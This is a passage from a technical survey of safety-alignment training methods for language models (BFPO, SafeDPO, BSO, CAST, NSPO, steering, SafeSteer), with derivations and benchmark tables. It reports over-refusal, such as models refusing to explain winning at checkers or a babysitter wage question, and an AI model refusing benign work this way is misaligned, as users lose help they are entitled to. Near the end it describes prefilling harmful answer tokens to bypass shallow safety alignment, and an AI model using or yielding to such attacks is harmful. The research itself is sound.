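BFPO made the model both safer and more helpful than DPO did on helpfulness data alone. Compared with DPO on both datasets, BFPO scored about 55 points higher on safety and 1.4 points lower on helpfulness. All these losses use whole responses, so the choice among them matters a great deal. However, BFPO's targets don't explain all of the improvement, since IPO came close without them. All the runs trained only one type of layer, which may have helped preserve the model's skills but can't explain the differences between the losses.

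BFPO also improved Zephyr, a version of Mistral that developers had already tuned for helpfulness. Training Zephyr with BFPO on 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from it raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8% and helpfulness from 11.0 to 14.4. DPO on the same prompts reached 74.4% and 13.1, so safety training increased average helpfulness with both losses.

SafeDPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss but edits the preference pairs. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. It discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe and leaves the rest unchanged. Kim and colleagues proved that this gives the same optimum as an infinite loss on unsafe responses, if the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. When both responses to a benign prompt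 are correctly labelled safe, SafeDPO leaves the pair unchanged, so the edits add no training signal towards refusal.

Kim and colleagues' method can also include a margin that pushes safe responses further above unsafe ones. The margin doesn't change the optimum, but it can speed up the move away from unsafe responses.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive SafeDPO as one case of a broader method, Bregman Safety Optimization. They subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. Let $s$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let $p$ be the probability that people find $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$. The best model then satisfies

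$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{-C(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes an unsafe and a safe answer equally often, and people find the unsafe one more helpful 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and $C = 3$, the best model writes the unsafe answer $4 \times e^{-3}$, or about 0.2, times as often as the safe one.

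BSO trains the model to match these ratios, measuring the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. One choice of divergence gives SafeDPO's loss. Nguyen and colleagues prefer another, which puts more weight on pairs that the model still gets badly wrong. If the model's odds after the penalty are nine to one in favour of the wrong response, the pair has a weight of 0.9 in SafeDPO and about 3.7 in BSO. At even odds, both weights are 0.5.

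In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO produced safer but somewhat less helpful responses than supervised fine-tuning. BSO improved the balance on both models. With the language model DeepSeek-V4 as judge, the Llama model trained with BSO ranked first for both helpfulness and safety. If a trade-off disappears when the same kind of loss weights its pairs differently, it can't be inherent to scoring whole responses. But these models are small, and the tests used prompts from a safety dataset and didn't measure over-refusal. Nguyen and colleagues warn that stronger safety optimisation may cause it.

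### Looking up the rules

Reasoning models need a separate test because safety training has made some of them much less useful. Datasets such as STAR-1 include safety rules in the reasoning that a model learns to imitate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that this teaches models to match a prompt to a rule and refuse. In their example, a model trained on STAR-1 and extra benign data refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because it reasoned that the request might count as harassment.

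The method puts 107 rules in a separate document that the model can choose to consult. The model first learns from about 3,500 examples, some with a lookup and some without. Reinforcement learning then gives each response a single reward and credits every token equally. A safe response to a harmful prompt scores 1.5. On a benign prompt that sounds alarming, a safe response scores 0.5, plus 1 if it answers the question, so a refusal loses two thirds of the available reward. Faulty lookups lower the reward.

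The table shows average scores on five safety tests and five over-refusal tests for models from the Qwen3 family.

| Qwen3 model | Safety before | Safety after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 65.7% | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 8 billion | 68.9% | 99.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 14 billion | 73.8% | 98.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% |

Training on STAR-1 and its benign data produced lower safety scores, at 83% to 88%, and more over-refusal, at 15% to 18%. A reward for whole responses therefore made these models much safer without increasing average over-refusal.

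However, these averages make the method look a little better than it is, partly because the benign training prompts came from OR-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard is one of the five over-refusal tests. The smallest model's refusal rate on that test fell from 19.8% to 6.0%, but its average on the other four rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. The larger models' averages on those four rose by about 2 percentage points. Wang, Wang and colleagues also used the same family of safety classifiers, Qwen3-Guard, to reward the models and to grade them. The method probably makes models refuse slightly more, though far less than training on STAR-1 does.

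The training also reduced the models' reasoning ability somewhat. Across five tests of mathematics, science and knowledge, they scored on average 1.1 to 2.5 points lower than untrained models that could look up the same rules. Some of this difference may be noise, since three of the tests were run only once.

Another experiment suggests that part of the loss of utility depends on where the model finds the rules. The researchers rewrote the training examples so that the rules appeared in the model's reasoning instead of coming from a lookup, then applied the same two stages of training. This version had the lowest reasoning scores of the four they compared, even though it also received one reward per response.

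The weighting of responses also matters. During reinforcement learning, the models looked up rules more and more often. To slow this, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to whichever behaviour, looking up rules or answering directly, was rarer among the responses to a prompt. In the smallest model, this raised the reasoning average from 76.5 to 79.1, but also over-refusal from 4.4% to 6.0%. A small penalty for each lookup worked badly. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped consulting the rules on benign prompts that sound alarming, and its reasoning average was only 74.5.

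### The trade-off that remains

A defender of token-level methods could reply that a better objective improves the trade-off without eliminating it. MoCAN's results support this. Huang, Li and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at several safety thresholds. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the resulting model scored higher than the original on both helpfulness and safety. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods they compared, including DPO and Safe RLHF. Yet models trained with a larger $\lambda$ still tended to be safer and less helpful.

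The other methods have similar settings. Zhang and colleagues normally draw equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples for each training step. When they mixed the data at random, BFPO's helpfulness rose from 12.8 to 15.6 and its share of harmless responses fell from 92.9% to 88.8%. In BSO, raising the penalty $C$ to 30 made the small Qwen model safer. At 40 and above, the model lost helpfulness without becoming safer, so that further loss came from a badly chosen setting.

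Part of the frontier comes from how researchers measure helpfulness. In the household-chemicals example, average helpfulness falls from 0.93 to 0.77 as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.6, mostly because the score counts the sentence on how to make a toxic gas as help. Perfect redaction would also remove that sentence and lose the same points. MoCAN's first evaluation could have this problem, because it measured both helpfulness and safety on the same prompts, which came from a safety dataset.

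But the frontier also appeared in a second evaluation, where GPT-4 Turbo judged helpfulness on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. Withholding dangerous details is unlikely to explain a loss of helpfulness on such instructions. At the closed-form optimum, $\lambda$ has no effect on a prompt whose possible responses are all equally safe. The safety model may have wrongly rated some harmless answers as less safe than others, in which case a more accurate judge would help. Interference through shared parameters may also have contributed, and a better judge or token scores would not prevent that unless training also limited which parameters the safety loss could change.

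## Confining safety updates to part of the model

A developer can keep a whole-response objective but limit where in the model it acts. Some methods train only selected components, and others remove part of each training update. The training methods below use supervised fine-tuning on complete answers, DPO or a single safety reward per response. If a model becomes just as safe this way but keeps more of its skills, whole-response scoring can't explain the skill loss it avoided, and interference between shared parameters would be the better explanation.

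### Training a quarter of the attention heads

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* proposes Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), which scores every attention head before safety training begins. Part of the score measures gradient conflict. The researchers compute one gradient on 500 harmful prompts and another on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each head $h$, they compare the directions of the two gradients:

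$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}$$

This is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposed.

The other part measures sensitivity. The researchers switch off one head at a time and record how much MMLU accuracy changes and how much the refusal rate on harmful prompts changes. They rank the heads on both measures, with ranks from 0 to 1, and combine everything into a conflict score:

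$$C(h) = O(h) \times e^{R_{\text{util}}(h) - R_{\text{safe}}(h)}$$

Suppose a head's gradients have a cosine of −0.2, and the head ranks 0.9 for general knowledge and 0.3 for refusal. Its score is $0.6 \times e^{0.6}$, or about 1.09. A head with a cosine of 0.2 and ranks of 0.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.22. CAST trains the quarter of heads with the lowest scores and freezes the rest.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gradients oppose each other moderately in some heads and agree in others. The conflict term alone averages 0.63 in the quarter of heads where it is highest, which corresponds to a cosine of about −0.26. The cosine is about 0.34 in the lowest quarter and close to zero in the other two.

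The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, half with harmful prompts and half with benign ones. They changed only the query matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. In the table, the first number is the average score on four tests of knowledge and mathematics. The second is the average percentage of harmful prompts the model resisted in three safety tests.

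| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter (CAST) | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

With the same loss and data, CAST kept most of the general ability that full training destroyed. It was slightly safer than full training on Llama but 7 to 8 points less safe on Qwen and Mistral, so some of the ability it kept on those two models may come from doing less safety training.

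### Fewer heads or better heads?

Most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. On general tests, CAST scored 24.6 points higher than full training for Llama, while training a random quarter of the heads scored 21.0 points higher. The gains were 23.4 and 20.6 points for Qwen, and 6.5 and 4.8 for Mistral. Choosing the heads by their scores therefore added 1.7 to 3.6 points. A bad choice could do more harm than a good choice helped, since training the highest-scoring quarter left Qwen almost 16 points below the random quarter and Mistral almost 12 below.

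Other results don't fit the idea that a few heads cause most of the damage. Training each quarter of Qwen's heads separately brought the general average down to between 53 and 55 for three of the four quarters. Training a random quarter left the average at 70.5, even though most of its heads come from those three. On Llama, training three quarters of the heads gave an average of 56.0 without the highest-scoring quarter and 57.8 without the lowest. Adding the missing quarter brought the average down to 36.8 in both cases, so the supposedly safe heads did slightly more damage than the risky ones when added last.

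Much of the damage from full training may have been to the model's habit of writing out its steps rather than to its knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed, from 68.6 to 67.8, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.0 to 24.2. In one example, a fully trained model answered a question about frogs in two lakes with only "66", while the CAST model wrote out the steps and got the right answer, 81.

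The ranking of heads also depends on the reference data. When the researchers used 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, Llama's lowest-scoring quarter of heads became the worst quarter to train, with a general average of 54.7, compared with 62.1 for the next quarter up. They suspect that other heads compensate when one is switched off during multi-step reasoning, which makes important heads look unimportant.

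None of the seven tests measures over-refusal. The appendix gives a single example, in which the fully trained model refused to calculate what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. The CAST model answered correctly, but one example is weak evidence of how often either model refuses benign prompts.

### Removing part of each step

A developer can also train all the parameters but restrict the direction in which they move. Sun and colleagues do this by orthogonal gradient projection. With perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that span the gradients of a few general reference tasks, each safety gradient $g$ becomes

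$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a general loss whose gradient is $(2, 1)$ and a safety loss whose gradient is $(-3, 1)$. The gradients conflict because their dot product, −5, is negative. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary gradient step on the safety loss moves the parameters by $(0.3, -0.1)$. To first order, this lowers the safety loss by 1 and raises the general loss by 0.5.

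The safety gradient's component along the general gradient, $(2, 1)$, is $(-2, -1)$. Subtracting it leaves $(-1, 2)$, which is perpendicular to the general gradient. The step is now $(0.1, -0.2)$. To first order, this step lowers the safety loss by 0.5, half as much as before projection, and leaves the general loss unchanged. If the safety gradient had been $(-2, -1)$, projection would have removed all of it and safety training would have stopped.

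Sun and colleagues proved that the projected step reduces the safety loss most steeply among steps that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. They say this result is local, applies to the chosen reference tasks, and does not guarantee that the model will keep every skill. Their experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones as reference data, which gave only two directions to avoid in a space with billions of dimensions.

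Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), the method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applies the same geometry to the inputs of each layer. Much of a transformer consists of layers that multiply an input $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta k = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)k = Wk$$

and the layer gives the same output as before. We can reuse the numbers above by letting $(2, 1)$ be a layer's input on a mathematics question and $(-3, 1)$ the safety gradient for its two weights. The ordinary step changes the layer's output on that question by 0.5, and the projected step changes it by 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.

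This result is exact for a step of any size. If every layer keeps its output, the next layer receives the same input, so the model's whole answer stays the same. The paper also proves that a small enough projected step can't make the safety objective worse, though it may not improve it either, as when projection removes the whole gradient.

Exact protection quickly becomes too strict. If the layer in the example also had to keep its output on a second input, $(1, 0)$, its weights could not change at all. NSPO therefore permits updates along directions that are barely present in the general data, as defined by a numerical cut-off. This makes the guarantee only approximate. The guarantee also covers only the 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and coding used to compute the projection.

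### What projection preserved

Sun and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. Without projection, the plain average of six general tests fell from 56.9 to 51.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.3 to 43.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. With projection, the averages were 55.0 and 47.9, and average safety was within a point of training without it. Projection therefore recovered between 60% and 80% of the loss under the same whole-response objective. Qwen's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without projection but only to 64.0 with it.

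The paper's summary figure is harder to interpret. It averages the percentage changes from the original model on all ten tests, including the safety tests, and projection raised it from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. About 7.5 points of that increase come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where accuracy rose from 0.53% to 3.03%. The original model had scored only 3.33%, so a small change in accuracy counted as a large percentage change.

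The reference directions may not protect specific skills as the theory suggests. When Sun and colleagues used only 200 mathematics problems as reference data, the fine-tuned model scored 3.44% on SimpleQA, compared with 0.79% without projection. This may be because the projection removes an effect common to many tasks, such as a general push away from answering.

NSPO is a purer test of whole-response training because a classifier gives each response a single safety reward. The table shows averages over seven safety tests and seven general tests. BFPO is the objective that combines safety and helpfulness labels.

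| Training | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: general | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 43.6 | 10.7% | 58.9 |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3% | 38.9 | 11.3% | 58.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7% | 44.2 | 8.0% | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1% | 43.0 | 3.2% | 59.1 |

NSPO cut the attack success rate by more than half on both models while hardly changing their general scores. The largest single loss was about 3 points, on Llama's instruction-following test. BFPO didn't reduce the general averages either, but the models trained with it were less safe than those trained with NSPO.

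NSPO learns from fresh responses, while DPO and BFPO learn from fixed pairs, so projection is not the only difference between these methods. A closer comparison used the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout. Without any constraint, the algorithm made the models safe but considerably less capable. Adding a KL penalty protected their capabilities but lost much of the safety gain, while projection preserved both. However, the paper compares projection with only one penalty strength, reported as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A better-tuned penalty might have come closer to matching projection.

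NSPO moved the parameters further than ordinary training did, even though it disturbed general skills less. The same thing happened in the two-weight example, where the solution that spared the benign prompt was further from the starting weights.

Some trade-off remains, because protecting more of the model's general ability leaves less room for safety training. Increasing the general data used for the projection from 500 to 2,000 examples improved general scores but worsened safety.

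Neither paper's main tests measure over-refusal, the refusal of benign prompts. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, where refusing is the right response, and none of NSPO's 14 benchmarks tests for it. The experiments show that whole-response training needn't cause much capability loss, but they don't show whether projection prevents needless refusals.

### Pushing along a safety direction

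Activation steering makes a model safer without optimising a training loss. A developer finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, then adds a vector along that direction to the activations as the model generates text. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on how much this improves alignment and reduces helpfulness in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

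They measure alignment, $B$, from −1 to 1, as the probability of an acceptable response minus that of an unacceptable one. Helpfulness, $P$, is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. At steering strength $r$, starting from $B_0$ and $P_0$, the bounds are

$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(a r + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big), \qquad P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1 - P_0)\, c\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} b^2 r^2\big)}$$

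The constants $a$ and $b$ reflect how strongly steering affects the target behaviour and unrelated answers, and $c$ reflects how tight the second bound is.

When the steering strength $r$ is small, alignment rises roughly in a straight line. If $B_0$ is −0.5 and $a$ is 1, the lower bound on alignment is −0.05 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.42 at a strength of 1. The damage term $\tfrac{1}{2} b^2 r^2$ quadruples whenever the strength doubles, so steering is worthwhile only when it is gentle.

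Unlike Chen and colleagues' upper bounds, the second formula implies a loss of helpfulness, but only when steering is strong. In Wolf and colleagues' results, $c$ is at most 0.5, so at zero strength the bound is above the model's actual helpfulness. With $c = 0.45$ and $b = 0.5$, the bound doesn't fall below the original helpfulness until $r$ exceeds about 3.1. In tests on two versions of Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the target behaviour. MMLU accuracy fell along a roughly parabolic curve, but the drop at 2.5 was modest.

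The second bound also assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of answers unrelated to safety. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needn't add such noise, because it makes many small changes that can take several behaviours into account. Their theorem therefore doesn't limit RLHF or DPO, but it shows that a safety method can make a model less useful without scoring complete responses.

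### Does safety have directions of its own?

Confining safety updates would be easiest if safety depended on a small part of the model that other skills didn't use. There is good evidence that safety depends heavily on a small part. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe responses by the model's internal activity, then ranked neurons by how closely they matched the classifier. They measured how much small changes to the parameters could increase the preference-training loss in the worst case. The highest-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the increase, while the same number of random neurons accounted for much less. But this doesn't show that the sensitive neurons serve only safety. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful and harmless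 reward models, for instance, shared many of their most active neurons.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find any. They compared the weights of a base model with those of its safety-trained version and identified the directions of greatest change. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

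Compared with random directions, these directions made the mathematical update more useful and the harmful update more harmful. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful update than for the mathematical one. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61% to 73%, and average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the supposed safety directions from such updates reduced both the accuracy gain and the added harmfulness. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered accuracy faster and did not reduce harmfulness any further.

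Comparing the updates directly gave a similar result. In models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematical update than with the harmful one. Models that learned safety through DPO showed the same pattern. The model's internal activity on harmful prompts also overlapped with its activity on mathematics problems, sometimes more than its activity on one set of harmful prompts overlapped with its activity on another.

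These findings are strong evidence against methods that try to isolate safety by its largest weight changes, but weaker evidence against the two projection methods, which identify the directions general tasks use and avoid them. Even when safety and general updates occupy the same region, a step can improve safety without harming general performance. In the two-parameter example, the two gradients lie in the same plane, yet $(-1, 2)$ is perpendicular to the general gradient and still makes progress on safety. The NSPO results suggest that large models have quite a lot of room for such steps, at least for mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

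### Directions that change during training

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety. A training step that avoids a direction to which safety is sensitive may still move the model to a point where the next step does not avoid it.

Suppose a model has a parameter $a$ that matters for a new task and a parameter $s$ that matters for safety. Near the starting point $(0, 0)$, the task loss is $-a - as$ and the safety loss is $s^2/2$. The first task gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step doesn't change $s$. But once $a$ is positive, raising $s$ also lowers the task loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps lead to $(0.1, 0)$, $(0.2, 0.01)$ and about $(0.3, 0.03)$.

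After a short training time $t$, $a$ is roughly $t$ and $s$ is roughly $t^2/2$. The safety loss is therefore about $t^4/8$, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times as large. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law. Their proof assumes that safety is sensitive to a few directions, that training starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the task loss bends the path towards them.

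The damage they describe as inevitable is inevitable only when all three conditions hold. Their main experiments confirm that safety is most sensitive to changes in a small number of directions. After full fine-tuning, a model's weight changes usually overlapped more with those directions when the dataset damaged safety, with one exception. They found no clear relationship when fine-tuning with LoRA. They didn't measure the bending itself, which requires a lot of computation in large models.

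The theory is about later training that damages safety, while this section is about safety training that damages other skills. But the algebra is the same with the roles reversed, and Sun and colleagues have some evidence that the problem occurs in this direction too. When they computed the reference directions once and never updated them, Qwen scored 1.50% on SimpleQA after DPO, about the same as without projection. Recomputing the directions every five steps raised the score to 3.35%. But its MMLU score was lower with the updated directions (72.8) than with the fixed ones (74.9).

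Springer and colleagues include null-space projection among the defences that can fail because of curvature, but curvature makes no difference for inputs that NSPO protects exactly. If each update leaves a layer's output on an input unchanged, so does their sum. Damage can still build up along the directions that NSPO's cut-off treats as unused, and on prompts unlike those in the reference data. Such prompts probably include benign questions that sound dangerous, since the reference data cover only common sense, mathematics and code.

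## Confining safety training to selected tokens

A developer can also apply the safety loss only to tokens connected with refusing. If models become less useful because training scores whole responses, this should preserve more usefulness than BFPO, MoCAN or NSPO, which all learn from judgements of complete responses. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on four open models.

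### How SafeSteer works

The method starts with a teacher, a copy of the model that refuses almost everything. One such teacher refused to answer a question about who Larry Page is. Li and colleagues make the teacher by activation steering, adding a refusal direction at one layer for every token. They find this direction using 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions.

The next step is to find the tokens that the teacher uses to refuse. The teacher writes eight refusals to each of the 160 harmless instructions, cut off after five tokens for Llama models and seven for Qwen models. At every position, Li and colleagues divide each vocabulary token's probability under the teacher by its probability under the original model, and the 200 tokens with the highest ratios get one vote each. The 50 tokens with the most votes across all positions become the safety tokens, which include "Sorry", "illegal"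 and "unethical".

Finally, a second copy of the model, the student, writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position in those answers, training compares the student's probabilities, $p_s$, with the teacher's, $p_t$, but only for the set $S$ of safety tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

If the sum covered the whole vocabulary, it would be a KL divergence, and the student would learn to copy the teacher in every respect. The sum instead covers only 50 tokens, although the loss still applies at every position in the answer. The probabilities of other tokens also change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the total probability of all other tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

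### SafeSteer beside whole-response training

In the table, the first number is the average attack success rate on seven safety tests, and the second is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding. DPO-Mix applies DPO to equal parts of helpfulness and safety preferences. W-DOOR, another token-level method, gives extra weight to important refusal tokens.

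| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87% / 71.68 | 4.59% / 68.90 | 5.26% / 63.61 | 3.75% / 63.64 |
| DPO-Mix | 1.70% / 67.10 | 8.89% / 61.44 | 4.42% / 61.62 | 15.76% / 61.20 |
| MoCAN | 1.13% / 69.35 | 4.92% / 68.44 | 2.74% / 57.79 | 3.64% / 62.65 |
| W-DOOR | 2.78% / 48.00 | 8.93% / 54.21 | 3.50% / 34.04 | 3.67% / 37.82 |
| BFPO | 1.14% / 71.49 | 3.75% / 69.48 | 5.34% / 63.07 | 2.49% / 63.02 |
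| NSPO | 1.18% / 71.42 | 4.68% / 68.86 | 5.35% / 63.21 | 3.75% / 63.08 |
| SafeSteer | 0.91% / 71.39 | 1.48% / 69.17 | 4.06% / 62.86 | 3.54% / 63.18 |

SafeSteer did best on Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the attack success rate by about two thirds without lowering average capability. Its seven safety scores average 1.60%, not the 1.48% printed in the paper, but this makes little difference. More than half of its lead over BFPO came from a single test, SORRY-Bench, where harmful requests succeeded 7.3% of the time against SafeSteer and 16.4% against BFPO.

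SafeSteer had less of an advantage on the other models. On Qwen3-4B, BFPO, NSPO and SafeSteer were within 0.3 points of one another on both measures. On Llama-3-8B, BFPO was safer than SafeSteer at almost the same capability. On Llama-3.2-3B, MoCAN was the safest but lost nearly 6 points of capability, while SafeSteer gained 1.2 points of safety and lost 0.75 points of capability. BFPO and NSPO lost about half a point of capability on that model and gained no safety.

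These results make it hard to argue that only a token-level loss can keep a model useful. BFPO, which doesn't use one, made three of the four models safer and lowered no model's average capability by more than about 0.6 points. W-DOOR, which treats tokens individually, reduced capability by far the most.

The whole-response methods may also be more effective than the table suggests. NSPO left Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate almost unchanged here, though its developers had reported a large fall on different tests. SafeSteer's clearest advantage is that it needed only 100 prompts and no general training data, while most of the other methods used a complete safety dataset.

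All these scores are for temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At temperature 1, where it samples tokens according to their probabilities, SafeSteer reduces capability more. Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and about half of that loss came from the mathematics test MATH, where its score fell from 35.4 to 23.8. On Llama-3-8B, BFPO was both safer than SafeSteer (3.10% against 3.91%) and more capable (61.1 against 60.1).

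### What the restriction contributes

The most direct test of SafeSteer's central idea uses the same teacher and changes only whether the loss covers the 50 safety tokens or the whole vocabulary. The table gives the average score on MATH and the coding test HumanEval.

| Model | Before training | 50 safety tokens | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
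| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.2 |

The restriction helped on all four models, though by less than a point on the Qwen models. Most of the difference was in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B solved 36.8% of the MATH problems with the restricted loss and 29.0% with the full one, while its coding scores were nearly equal.

However, Li and colleagues don't report attack success rates for the full-vocabulary version. It may have lost more capability because it became safer, in which case the two versions would just be different points on the same trade-off.

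The formula gives some reason to suspect this. A full KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the teacher. The restricted sum, as printed, is lowest when the student gives each safety token only $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability, because the sum leaves out the probability that moves to other tokens. If the teacher opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time, the full loss is lowest when the student does so 90% of the time, and the restricted loss when it does so 33% of the time. Training on 100 prompts probably stops well short of either value, but the restricted loss still favours less refusal than the full loss does.

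This experiment compares two token-level losses, since both versions give the student a target at every token. So even with attack success rates, it couldn't settle the case against whole-response losses.

Li and colleagues reported both safety and capability scores for a variant that uses the same 50 tokens. They rescaled the safety tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 before comparing student and teacher. The loss then depends only on the tokens' relative probabilities, so it doesn't limit their total probability. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the attack success rate to 0.21% and average capability to 66.13. The variant was safer than SafeSteer on three of the four models but less capable on all four, so choosing the right tokens doesn't remove the trade-off by itself.

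### Does the student refuse too much?

The teacher refuses between 96% and 100% of harmless instructions, so its student might well learn to refuse them too. Li and colleagues tested for this by searching the student's answers to the 805 ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval for phrases such as "I cannot" and "illegal".

| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.24% | 3.98% |
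| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.37% | 2.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.11% | 2.24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.61% | 1.24% |

The students didn't inherit the teacher's habit. One likely reason is that they imitated the teacher only on harmful prompts, and all four models could already distinguish most harmful prompts from harmless ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that can already refuse.

But refusals nearly doubled on both Qwen models, and AlpacaEval is an easy test of over-refusal because few of its instructions sound dangerous. Released models over-refuse mostly on prompts near the boundary of what they should refuse, and Li and colleagues did not test such prompts. AlpacaEval's own measure compares the quality of a model's answers with those of an older model. SafeSteer's win rates on this measure fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points, more than BFPO's did on every model.

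### Why safety training stops after a few tokens

SafeSteer's results depended heavily on where its safety tokens came from. Selecting from only the first token of the teacher's refusals gave words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and selecting from the first seven tokens added words that give a reason, such as "unethical". When Li and colleagues used responses from the original Llama-3-8B instead of the teacher's, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks, and training on them raised the attack success rate on one test, JailbreakBench, from 1% to 75%. Their explanation is that Llama-3-8B's own safety training had barely affected its responses beyond the opening words.

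Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this problem shallow safety alignment. They found that a safety-trained model differed from its base model mainly in the first few tokens of its answers to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the safety-trained version's answer with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

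A whole-response loss permits this shortcut because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability near zero, so does the whole answer, even if the model would be likely to complete it once given that token.

Still, scoring whole responses doesn't necessarily make safety shallow, because the optimal model under a whole-response loss can recover quite reliably from a dangerous start. Suppose that, after such a start, the reference model completes the response 99% of the time and breaks off with a refusal 1% of the time. If completing it has a loss of 1 and breaking off has a loss of 0, the optimal model under a KL penalty breaks off 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 89% of the time with $\beta = 0.15$.

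In practice, safety training seldom teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening, partly because such openings are rare in training. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples that begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

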